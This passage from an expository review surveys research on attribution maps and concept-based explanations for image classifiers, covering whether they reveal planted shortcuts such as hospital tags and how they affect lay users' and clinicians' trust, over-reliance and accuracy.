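- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of the same tagged image. A variant compares the normal network's map with the faulty network's true explanation. Both should be low, because the normal network doesn't use the tag.

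The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm, normal network against the true explanation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm, both networks | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

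The researchers count 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high, so the maps did mark the tag when it was present and the network used it. But the maps of networks that ignored the tag were also moderately similar to a map of the tag alone. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for networks that ignored the tag (0.76) than for networks that relied on it (0.71).

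The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone. SSIM gives a score of 1 to any window where both maps are blank. The true explanation is blank everywhere except at the tag, so even an empty map would score close to 1, and some of the similarity in the table may come from blank areas. For the hand X-rays, the gap ranges from 0.09 for the gradient to 0.21 for integrated gradients. Guided Backpropagation has the highest known-signal score but also the most false alarms, as expected from a method that tends to redraw the image.

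The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Guided Backpropagation's maps of untagged X-rays hardly differed between faulty and normal networks, so they would not have revealed the fault. The other three methods' maps did change, scoring below 0.4, which the researchers count as weak similarity. An engineer still couldn't use the change, because she has no normal network to compare with, and two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown signal.

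All four methods missed the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. The known-signal scores were between 0.13 and 0.21 for the hand X-rays and no higher than 0.35 for any collection. However, another table in the paper's appendix seems to report the same comparison for hand X-rays with values from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the size of the failure is uncertain. Blur is difficult for these methods because a map can mark the background but can't show whether the network responds to its blurriness or to something else in it.

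### Concept activation vectors

The study also tested a method that answers questions about named features instead of marking regions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it as TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a user proceeds as follows:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. About 30 images of a concept were enough in some of their tests.
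2. Record the network's representations of both sets at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them.
3. Take the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the concept. This is the concept activation vector, $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate whether the "zebra" score would rise if its representation moved slightly in that direction.

If $h$ is the class score as a function of the layer's representation $r(x)$, the sensitivity of image $x$ to the concept is

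$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(r(x)\big)\cdot v$$

Suppose the layer has two numbers and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. An image with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and one with gradient (−1, 0.5) has a sensitivity of −0.2. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images with positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivity, the score is 0.8.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so 0.001 counts as much as 10. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that using more random images makes the vector more stable, but the variation in the score often stops falling, apparently because some images have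 sensitivities so close to zero that tiny changes in the vector reverse their sign.

Kim and colleagues compared TCAV with attribution maps by adding captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They varied how often the caption was correct, trained a network on each version, and tested the networks on photographs without captions to find out which had relied on the text. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. They then showed 50 crowd workers the attribution maps and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Workers correctly identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. These workers knew which two features to compare, so attribution maps can fail even after someone has named the shortcut.

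In the 2022 study, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It gave no false positives for normal networks. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly. A user who doesn't think to test the tag will therefore see a chart that looks normal even if the network is faulty.

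Automatic concept discovery could in principle remove this limitation. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and tests them as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried its segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

A third kind of explanation lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. If the test image has a tag and the network relies on it, more of the top-ranked training images will also have tags. But the user has to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the listed images have in common.

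### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to assess networks that classify dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that there might be spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

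| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No explanation led participants to clearly reject the faulty network when they had not been told about the shortcut. Of those who had been told, only TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV scores each concept separately, so someone looking for a particular signal can check its score directly, provided that signal is among the concepts tested. SmoothGrad users had to judge from the maps, and on dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad's scores for faulty and normal networks differed by only 0.03.

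Among participants who had no warning, each type of explanation lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. Adebayo and colleagues do not count this as detection, because a neutral rating is not a rejection. That is reasonable if the rating decides whether a hospital uses the network, since a neutral assessor would not stop it. But participants without explanations rated the two networks equally, while those shown SmoothGrad or TCAV lowered their median only for the faulty one. This suggests that these explanations conveyed something about the fault. With influential training images, the median was 3 for both networks, so these seem only to have made people more suspicious.

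A median of 3 on a five-point scale could mean that everyone was unsure, or that nearly half the group rejected the network and nearly half approved of it. The rating also depends on both whether participants notice a fault and whether they think it matters. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. An experimenter who wants to measure whether participants notice a fault should ask them what the network relies on, as in the wolf and husky experiment, and ask separately whether they would use it.

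In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues had seen similar hesitation about the network that relied on backgrounds. Participants gave it a median rating of 2 when shown gradient or SmoothGrad maps, and most said the maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended the network. Participants firmly rejected another network, trained on wrongly labelled images, but mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

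### Plain predictions as a competitor

Sixt and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find biases more reliably than a sorted display of the network's predictions does. They used the artificial animals from the Two4Two study, which come in two kinds with different leg positions, and made colour and block shape partly predictive of the kind too. They divided 240 people into three groups and asked each person, for each of five attributes, whether the network used it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

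One group saw 50 images arranged by the network's output, with no explanation, and answered 80.8% of the questions correctly. Another saw counterfactuals, images that gradually change until the network's answer changes, and scored 84.5%, not a significant improvement. A third saw regions that an algorithm had grouped into concepts and scored 32.2%. Participants complained that the highlighting covered the whole animal, so they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or posture mattered. Attribution maps also have difficulty separating features that occupy the same place.

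Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias but made them worse at judging the irrelevant background, a trade-off the overall scores don't show. With counterfactuals, 82% answered correctly about colour, compared with 59% for the plain display, but only 79% answered correctly about the background, compared with 96%. The counterfactuals changed the background very slightly, and some participants took this as evidence that it mattered. All the participants had a list of attributes to consider, which an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have.

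### Explainer divergence scores

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations often do contain information about unknown shortcuts. They argued that the three measures of Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret and can't be used to compare different kinds of explanation. In a test with artificial heatmaps, ideal maps had a cause-for-concern score of 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, although the ideal maps differed clearly between faulty and normal networks. Noise can score this close to 1 because SSIM depends on scale. If the values in two maps are small compared with the formula's constants, the maps score near 1 whatever they show.

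Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a second classifier. For each planted signal they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks. They gave the second classifier explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained it to tell which kind had produced each explanation. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 50% means that it found no useful information. In theory, a perfect classifier's average loss $\ell$, in bits, would also measure how far the two sets of explanations differ:

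$$\ell = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is 0 if faulty and normal networks produce explanations with the same distribution and 1 if their explanations never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead because real classifiers rarely come close enough to this ideal.

The experiments used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The planted shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image. Integrated gradients produced the heatmaps, and a method other than TCAV produced the concepts.

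| Collection and signal | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, a classifier trained on heatmaps identified faulty networks almost perfectly, even from images that lacked the signal and came from classes that had never contained it. Yet the cause-for-concern scores for the same heatmaps were above 0.8, which would suggest that the heatmaps reveal little. The results differ because the scores use SSIM, which measures how alike two maps look overall, while a trained classifier can use any consistent difference. If faulty networks always made one corner pixel slightly brighter, SSIM would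 stay close to 1 and the classifier could still be right every time.

Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't see this information, so their result is compatible with the user study. Their title says explanations may be effective for detecting "unknown" shortcuts, which is true only in a limited sense. The second classifier didn't need the square's location, but it was trained on 70 networks that relied on that square. An engineer with one network has no such collection, and to build it she would have to choose a shortcut to plant. The scores do not show whether a classifier trained to detect squares would also detect a hospital tag.

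### Fair and biased face recognition

In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) studied a fault that, unlike the horse tag, doesn't occupy a place in the image. They trained one face-recognition network on a balanced set of synthetic faces, and two biased networks on sets in which either the light-skinned or the dark-skinned faces appeared only from the front. Forty people then compared maps from the fair network with maps from a biased one, in 32 trials each. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that had exposed the horse tag.

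When the biased network's training data showed dark-skinned faces only from the front, participants chose the fair network in 52.8% of trials, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.36). When the data showed light-skinned faces only from the front, they chose the biased network in 58.1% of trials (p = 0.005). Their confidence was not systematically related to which network was fair.

The second result shows a preference in the wrong direction, not just a failure to notice the bias. It may be less certain than its p-value implies, because the binomial test assumes independent choices and each person made many. But neither pairing provides any evidence that the maps helped. This is unsurprising, since the biased networks lacked training data for certain faces in certain poses, and no region of a face corresponds to missing data. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of skin tone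 and pose would test for the problem directly, but someone would have to think of checking that combination.

### Automated searches since 2025

More recent work has focused on automating the search, so that it depends less on a person noticing something odd in one map. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train two more networks to compare with the one being audited. One learns the same task from data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and the other learns to predict that attribute. If the audited network ranks image regions much as the attribute predictor does, and the balanced network doesn't, the audited network has probably used the attribute as a shortcut. The method worked on chest X-rays and brain scans, where people can't see which features reveal a patient's sex. The user doesn't need to know where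 the shortcut is or what it looks like, but must name the attribute and have labels for it.

*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attribution over recognisable parts of many images, such as eyes. In a test with a planted watermark, these totals clearly showed the watermark once about 15% of the relevant training images contained it. All the test images used for the maps had the watermark, so this result too is for a signal that is present in the images examined. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps to separate several shortcuts in one network. In chest X-rays, the regions linked to the shortcuts lay outside the lungs, while those linked to the diagnosis mostly overlapped the lungs.

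Clustering attribution maps, as SpRAy does, comes closest to searching for a shortcut without first naming one. SpRAy often failed in Delzer and Bender's own trial, but they knew of no other broadly suitable way to find which images contain a shortcut, apart from manual labelling.

After a search finds a feature, someone still has to decide whether it is a shortcut. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that a faithful map of a COVID-19 X-ray highlights a side marker just as it does a cloudy patch of lung. A radiologist can dismiss the marker because she knows it is unrelated to the disease. For a less familiar feature, such as the patient's position, researchers need images in which they know the feature is not correlated with the disease, such as those from a ward that X-rays every patient, sick or healthy, in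 the same position.

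## Attribution maps and lay users' judgement

Most people who see an attribution map are deciding whether to accept a classifier's answer about an image, not searching the network for shortcuts, and the map is supposed to help them decide. Researchers have tested whether it does by measuring reported trust, agreement (how often participants go along with the classifier) and accuracy (how often participants' own answers are right). The three measures often give different results.

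### Müller's review of 68 user studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps, most of them with lay participants. The review covers what participants did, such as how many images they classified correctly, but not their ratings of trust or satisfaction. In 47 of the studies, researchers compared showing participants a map with showing them no explanation.

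| Effect of maps on performance | Studies reporting it | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Some null result | 33 | 70.2% |
| Some cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares total more than 100% because one study can count in all three rows, for instance if maps helped with some images but not with others and also slowed people down. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages, since they don't reflect how large or consistent each effect was. A study with many conditions also has more chances to produce at least one benefit. Only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis, so some of the benefits and costs may be due to chance.

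Whether maps helped depended more on the participants' task than on the attribution method. In about half of the studies, people judged the model, for example by predicting its output or reporting whether it relied on a shortcut. In most of the others, they judged the image, usually by deciding, with the classifier's help, what it showed. Maps often helped people judge the model but seldom helped them judge the image.

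Attribution maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias. Müller counts the 200-person study of dog classifiers among these successes because maps lowered people's ratings of the faulty network, but Adebayo and colleagues, who ran the study, drew a more pessimistic conclusion. Maps also worked well as teaching material. People who received them as feedback while learning to distinguish similar-looking classes did better on a later test.

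Müller argues that a map shows where the classifier found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence, so a map helps when people don't know where to look. Maps made no difference when people estimated age from photographs of faces. Participants presumably knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to judge age from them.

The benefits also depended on whether the classifier was right, since maps helped people judge the model mostly when its predictions were wrong. Someone asked to predict a classifier's answer for a clear photograph of a husky will probably say "husky", and if the classifier is right, the map can't improve that guess. It can help only when the classifier does something unexpected, such as answering "wolf" because of the snow.

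When people judged the image, maps helped them only if the classifier's prediction was correct. The highlighted region then usually contains features that identify the class, which helps a person who had overlooked them. When the prediction is wrong, the map highlights whatever seemed to support it, which gives the person a reason to repeat the error. Müller notes that older research on visual inspection also found that automatic markers helped people when the markers were right and misled them when they were wrong. A map that shows a developer why a classifier fails may therefore lead a user to accept a wrong prediction.

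### Predicting what a classifier will do

Colin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM helped people predict the wolf and husky classifier's answers, and they gave people the same task with two other classifiers. One correctly distinguished two kinds of leaf that look similar to lay people, and maps helped participants learn to predict its answers too. The other often confused two similar species of fox, and maps did not help people predict its answers. Müller suggests that this was because the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. If a map highlights the same part of the animal for either species, people can't use it to predict which species the classifier will choose.

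In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, workers using attribution maps identified the more important feature 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. Each of the 50 workers completed six tasks about a single network, covering three classes and two attribution methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they saw four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales.

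The workers' results varied systematically, even though their average of 52% was close to what guessing would produce. Whenever the maps from one method led workers to the right answer, the maps from the other did not. For the network trained with captions that always matched the photographs, workers thought the caption mattered more for cabs, although the network relied mainly on the picture. The workers had only four photographs to judge from, whereas Colin and colleagues trained their participants over several rounds. The longer training may explain part of the difference, but people who see a map in an application seldom receive it.

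Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *X-ToM*, measured whether people knew when a model would succeed and when it would fail. Let $R$ be the cases that the model gets right and $W$ those it gets wrong. Let $E_R$ be the cases in which a person expects it to be right, and $E_W$ those in which she expects it to be wrong. In simplified form, justified positive trust (JPT) and justified negative trust (JNT) are

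$$\mathrm{JPT} = \frac{|E_R \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \mathrm{JNT} = \frac{|E_W \cap W|}{|W|}$$

Neither JPT nor JNT is very informative alone. A person who always expects the model to be right has a JPT of 100% and a JNT of 0%. If her expectations are unrelated to whether the model is right, the two add up to about 100%, so only a higher total shows that she can tell right answers from wrong ones. If users accept an answer exactly when they expect it to be right, those who accept 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones have a JPT of 85% and a JNT of 15%, which total 100%. Those who accept 82.5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones have a JPT of 82.5% and a JNT of 80%, which total 162.5%.

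The experiment used a system that recognises body parts, poses and actions in photographs of people. Akula and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people with no background in computer vision to three groups. One saw only the system's answers, and another also saw attribution maps. The third used X-ToM, a program that answers a user's questions by revealing small circles of a blurred photograph. It chooses the circles using a running estimate of what the user already understands. Everyone then predicted what the system would detect in new photographs. The X-ToM group scored significantly higher than the others on both kinds of justified trust, while the group that saw maps did no better than the group that saw only answers.

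The comparison favoured X-ToM. The system can find an arm directly or infer it from a hand or the upper body, and the test questions covered all three processes. X-ToM's explanations distinguished between these processes, but an attribution map shows only which regions mattered. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from maps.

### How correct a map has to be

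Maps might fail to help people simply because they are unfaithful. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by creating explanations whose correctness they knew exactly. Their 200 participants saw irregular curves, each with an added peak or valley, and predicted how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI always put curves with an added peak in one class and curves with an added valley in the other. Every curve also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to know which part determined the class.

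The researchers varied correctness by sliding the highlighted area sideways, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the real feature. Each participant saw only one level of correctness, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the real feature | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could state the rule |
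|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so participants gained very little from a heatmap with 70% overlap. Reducing the overlap to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, which matters because competing attribution methods may well differ by about that much.

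The averages do not show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 answers, while many of the others scored close to chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Of the 23 successful participants, 11 still could not state the rule correctly.

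Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. The share who agreed that they understood how the AI worked was 40% at 70% overlap, 37% at 55% overlap, and 59% with fully correct heatmaps. Ratings were related to performance only in this last group, so a satisfaction questionnaire would probably not reveal that a map was misleading its users.

Baer and colleagues used curves so that people could not rely on what they already knew. With a photograph, a viewer might recognise the object even if the map is slightly misplaced, or might assume that the classifier uses the same features she does. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the less correct heatmaps failed to help people or drew them away from the right part of the curve. Colin and colleagues compared real attribution methods on photographs and found no clear link between how well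 maps scored on correctness measures and how well people predicted the classifier's output. However, those maps also differed in appearance and complexity, so the effect of correctness is hard to isolate.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 participants. Two were heatmaps, one from Grad-CAM and one from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. The other two matched parts of the image to patches of training photographs. Many of the images showed bird species that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the researchers removed the class names so that participants had to use the explanations.

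In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The four-way task is the better test, because finding every explanation convincing doesn't help a person choose between them.

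Participants did better than chance, so the explanations contained some information about which prediction was right. But without class names, participants had little other information to use. As Müller points out, doing better than chance under these conditions doesn't show that the maps would help someone who can also read the classifier's answer.

Participants nevertheless preferred a model with explanations and would switch to one without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. People may therefore choose a less accurate classifier because it offers explanations, even if those explanations do little to help them spot its errors.

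Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included the comparison that HIVE lacks. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 gave it and the network's confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some saw nothing more, while others also saw one of four kinds of picture:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which marks a limited set of pixels that together give the class a high score
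- a salient-object map from a separate program that highlights the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier
- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly

Half of the participants judged everyday ImageNet photographs and half judged photographs of dog breeds. The table shows how often they were right.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
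|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, but similar photographs were significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with either Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs than with the confidence score alone. Müller suggests that when participants didn't know the breed, the pictures made them more likely to accept the classifier's label.

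The researchers deliberately chose a difficult set of photographs. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, partly because the set included adversarial images, photographs altered slightly to fool it, which accounted for half of its errors. If participants saw correct and incorrect labels in the same proportions, a person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, which is better than any group did on dog breeds.

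Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated accuracy for an ordinary mix of unaltered photographs. As a baseline, they used a program that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, the program was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw confidence scores were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. On dog breeds, the program was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse with or without heatmaps.

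They also checked three common automatic scores that measure how well a map overlaps with a hand-drawn box around the object. None of the scores reliably predicted how much the map helped people judge labels.

### Placebo explanations

The salient-object map is a placebo explanation. It looks like an account of the classifier's decision, but the program that makes it doesn't use the classifier. In the ordinary mix of ImageNet photographs, people with this map also beat the threshold program, by at least about six percentage points, while people with only the confidence score beat it by four. The heatmaps' apparent benefit may therefore have come from pointing to the main object rather than from revealing anything about the classifier.

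When Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the wolf and husky classifier's output, Grad-CAM helped considerably but placebos did not. The contrast makes sense because people need information about a classifier to predict its output, but not to decide whether a photograph shows a lorikeet. An experiment without a placebo condition can't separate the effect of the information in a map from a placebo effect.

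Uninformative explanations can also increase trust. In a 2018 study, Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, and found that highlighting words at random made participants more willing to follow the machine's predictions. A rise in agreement is therefore not evidence that people have learned anything about the model from an explanation.

Müller found that map quality had surprisingly little effect on people's performance in studies that varied it. In the age-estimation study, people were as accurate with distorted maps as with normal ones. Well-placed maps could even do harm. In one study, they made people agree with the classifier whether or not it was right.

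### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a classifier's wrong answers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how it affects people's accuracy. Each of their 623 lay participants judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was harmless or a melanoma, once with the classifier's help and once without. The classifier was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two.

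Participants who saw the classifier's prediction also saw its confidence. Some got no other help, while others also got a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that accepts images. The table shows how many percentage points the classifier's help added to people's accuracy.

| Shown with the prediction | All photographs | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
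|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The four conditions come in the same order in every column. The written explanation raised overall accuracy most, but it also did the most damage when the classifier was wrong. Judged on overall accuracy alone, it would look like the best condition. All the overall gains depend on the classifier being right on ten of the twelve photographs. If the Grad-CAM condition had the same effects with a less accurate classifier, people would do better without the classifier's help once it was right less than about 62% of the time.

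Most of the over-reliance came from seeing the prediction. Adding a Grad-CAM map changed the results by less than one percentage point in either direction, too little to conclude that it protected people from the classifier's errors or made them more likely to accept them. Other maps did worse in a study Müller describes, where people who saw them agreed more often with low-confidence predictions and less often with high-confidence ones, the opposite of what a useful explanation should achieve.

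*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) attributes over-reliance to people treating an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of weighing its content. It cites an experiment in which people handled an AI's wrong predictions best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. The placebo results fit this account, since people can take even a random or irrelevant explanation as a sign of competence.

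The account also suggests that making people commit to their own answer before they see the classifier's could help, even without better maps. Xu and colleagues randomly varied this order. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw it first did worse than those who had already made their own decision.

### Reported trust and calibration

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of AI systems and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and users' trust. This doesn't show that the extra trust was justified, and Atf and Lewis argue that developers should aim for systems that deserve trust instead of focusing only on users' immediate trust.

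*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the way researchers introduce a classifier affects how well people's trust matches its performance. The researchers showed 418 people in Britain a classifier's verdicts on 15 skin lesions. Each verdict came with a melanoma score, a score for how familiar that kind of image was to the classifier, and a map made with integrated gradients. Because everyone saw maps, the study doesn't test whether maps help.

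Some participants saw no examples beforehand. Others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or both. A last group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction and the map considerably. Only this warning made a fairly dependable difference compared with seeing no examples. It affected ratings of individual cases but not answers to a general questionnaire about trust. The researchers found no evidence that people's trust became better calibrated over the 15 cases.

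Each participant saw one of five sets of lesions, which differed in how often the classifier was right. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a participant's ratings and the classifier's performance on the set that participant saw. For ratings of individual cases, the set explained on average about 31% of the variation in this distance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed how good the predictions were.

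That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70%, and the classifier is right on 60% of one set and 90% of another. The distances are then 10 and 20 points, so the set explains all the variation in distance even though nobody responded to what they saw. The raw trust ratings avoid this problem, and the set explained only about 6% of their variation. The analysis also averaged each person's ratings over all 15 cases, so it can't show whether people trusted the right verdicts more than the wrong ones.

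For each case, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction and estimated how trustworthy and how accurate it was. The three ratings were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.93. When lay people say how much they trust a prediction, they may mostly be reporting how likely they think it is to be right.

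## Attribution maps in clinical diagnosis

Clinicians can check a classifier's heatmaps against medical knowledge that the lay people who judged photographs of moles mostly lacked. A clinician who knows how pneumonia looks on a chest X-ray should become suspicious if the map for "pneumonia" highlights a collarbone, and may look again if it highlights a patch of lung she had passed over. If maps help anyone accept right answers and reject wrong ones, they should help clinicians.

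### Chest X-rays with maps, text or both

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners, from medical students to doctors training as radiologists. All had learned to read chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, an AI system suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was not present, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for the other 20. The written explanations imitated radiology reports, describing the evidence for a finding, including its location and size. Participants thought they were using four different systems, but all the suggestions came from one classifier, which was right 70% of the time.

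Three experienced radiologists had already judged which suggestions were right and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. The two judgements can differ, since a system may correctly suggest pneumonia but mark the wrong part of the lung, or wrongly suggest a haemorrhage but mark a real abnormality that resembles one. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and compared the four combinations of right or wrong suggestion and high or low rating. The table shows the general pattern.

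| | Explanation rated low | Explanation rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | Helps people notice the error | Leads people to accept the error |
| Suggestion right | Leads people to doubt a correct finding | Helps people accept a correct finding |

Written explanations were the most persuasive, whatever their quality. When the system's suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with the text alone than with the text and map together, and 6.2 points less accurate than with the map alone. When the text for a wrong suggestion was highly rated, they were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the system than when they saw no explanation.

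Adding a map to the text therefore reduced over-reliance, but when the suggestion was right and the explanation poor, people did 5.7 points better with text alone than with both, because the text led them to accept the right answer anyway. Over all 80 X-rays the gains and losses cancelled out, and Kayser and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the four conditions.

The combination did best when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. Accuracy was then 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the suggestion, a map alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Some of the study's effects lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons, but the combination's advantage in the matching cases remained significant.

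A clinician can't choose to see only the matching cases, so whether maps help her depends on how often a wrong suggestion comes with a map that looks wrong. The study can't be used to estimate how often that happens in a hospital, because its X-rays were chosen to spread the ratings evenly. The radiologists also rated the maps' medical content, not their faithfulness to the classifier, so a map that correctly showed the classifier relying on a hospital tag would have received a low rating.

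Participants' preferences would have been a bad guide to which explanation to use. They liked the written explanations best and ranked the maps last, slightly below no explanation. They also estimated that the system with maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier.

### Models trained to be biased

The classifier in that study made ordinary errors, but Sarah Jabbour and colleagues used deliberately biased models in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. One model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heatmaps highlighted bones, because low bone density is a sign of age. Bones have nothing to do with pneumonia, so a clinician could in principle spot the fault from the heatmap.

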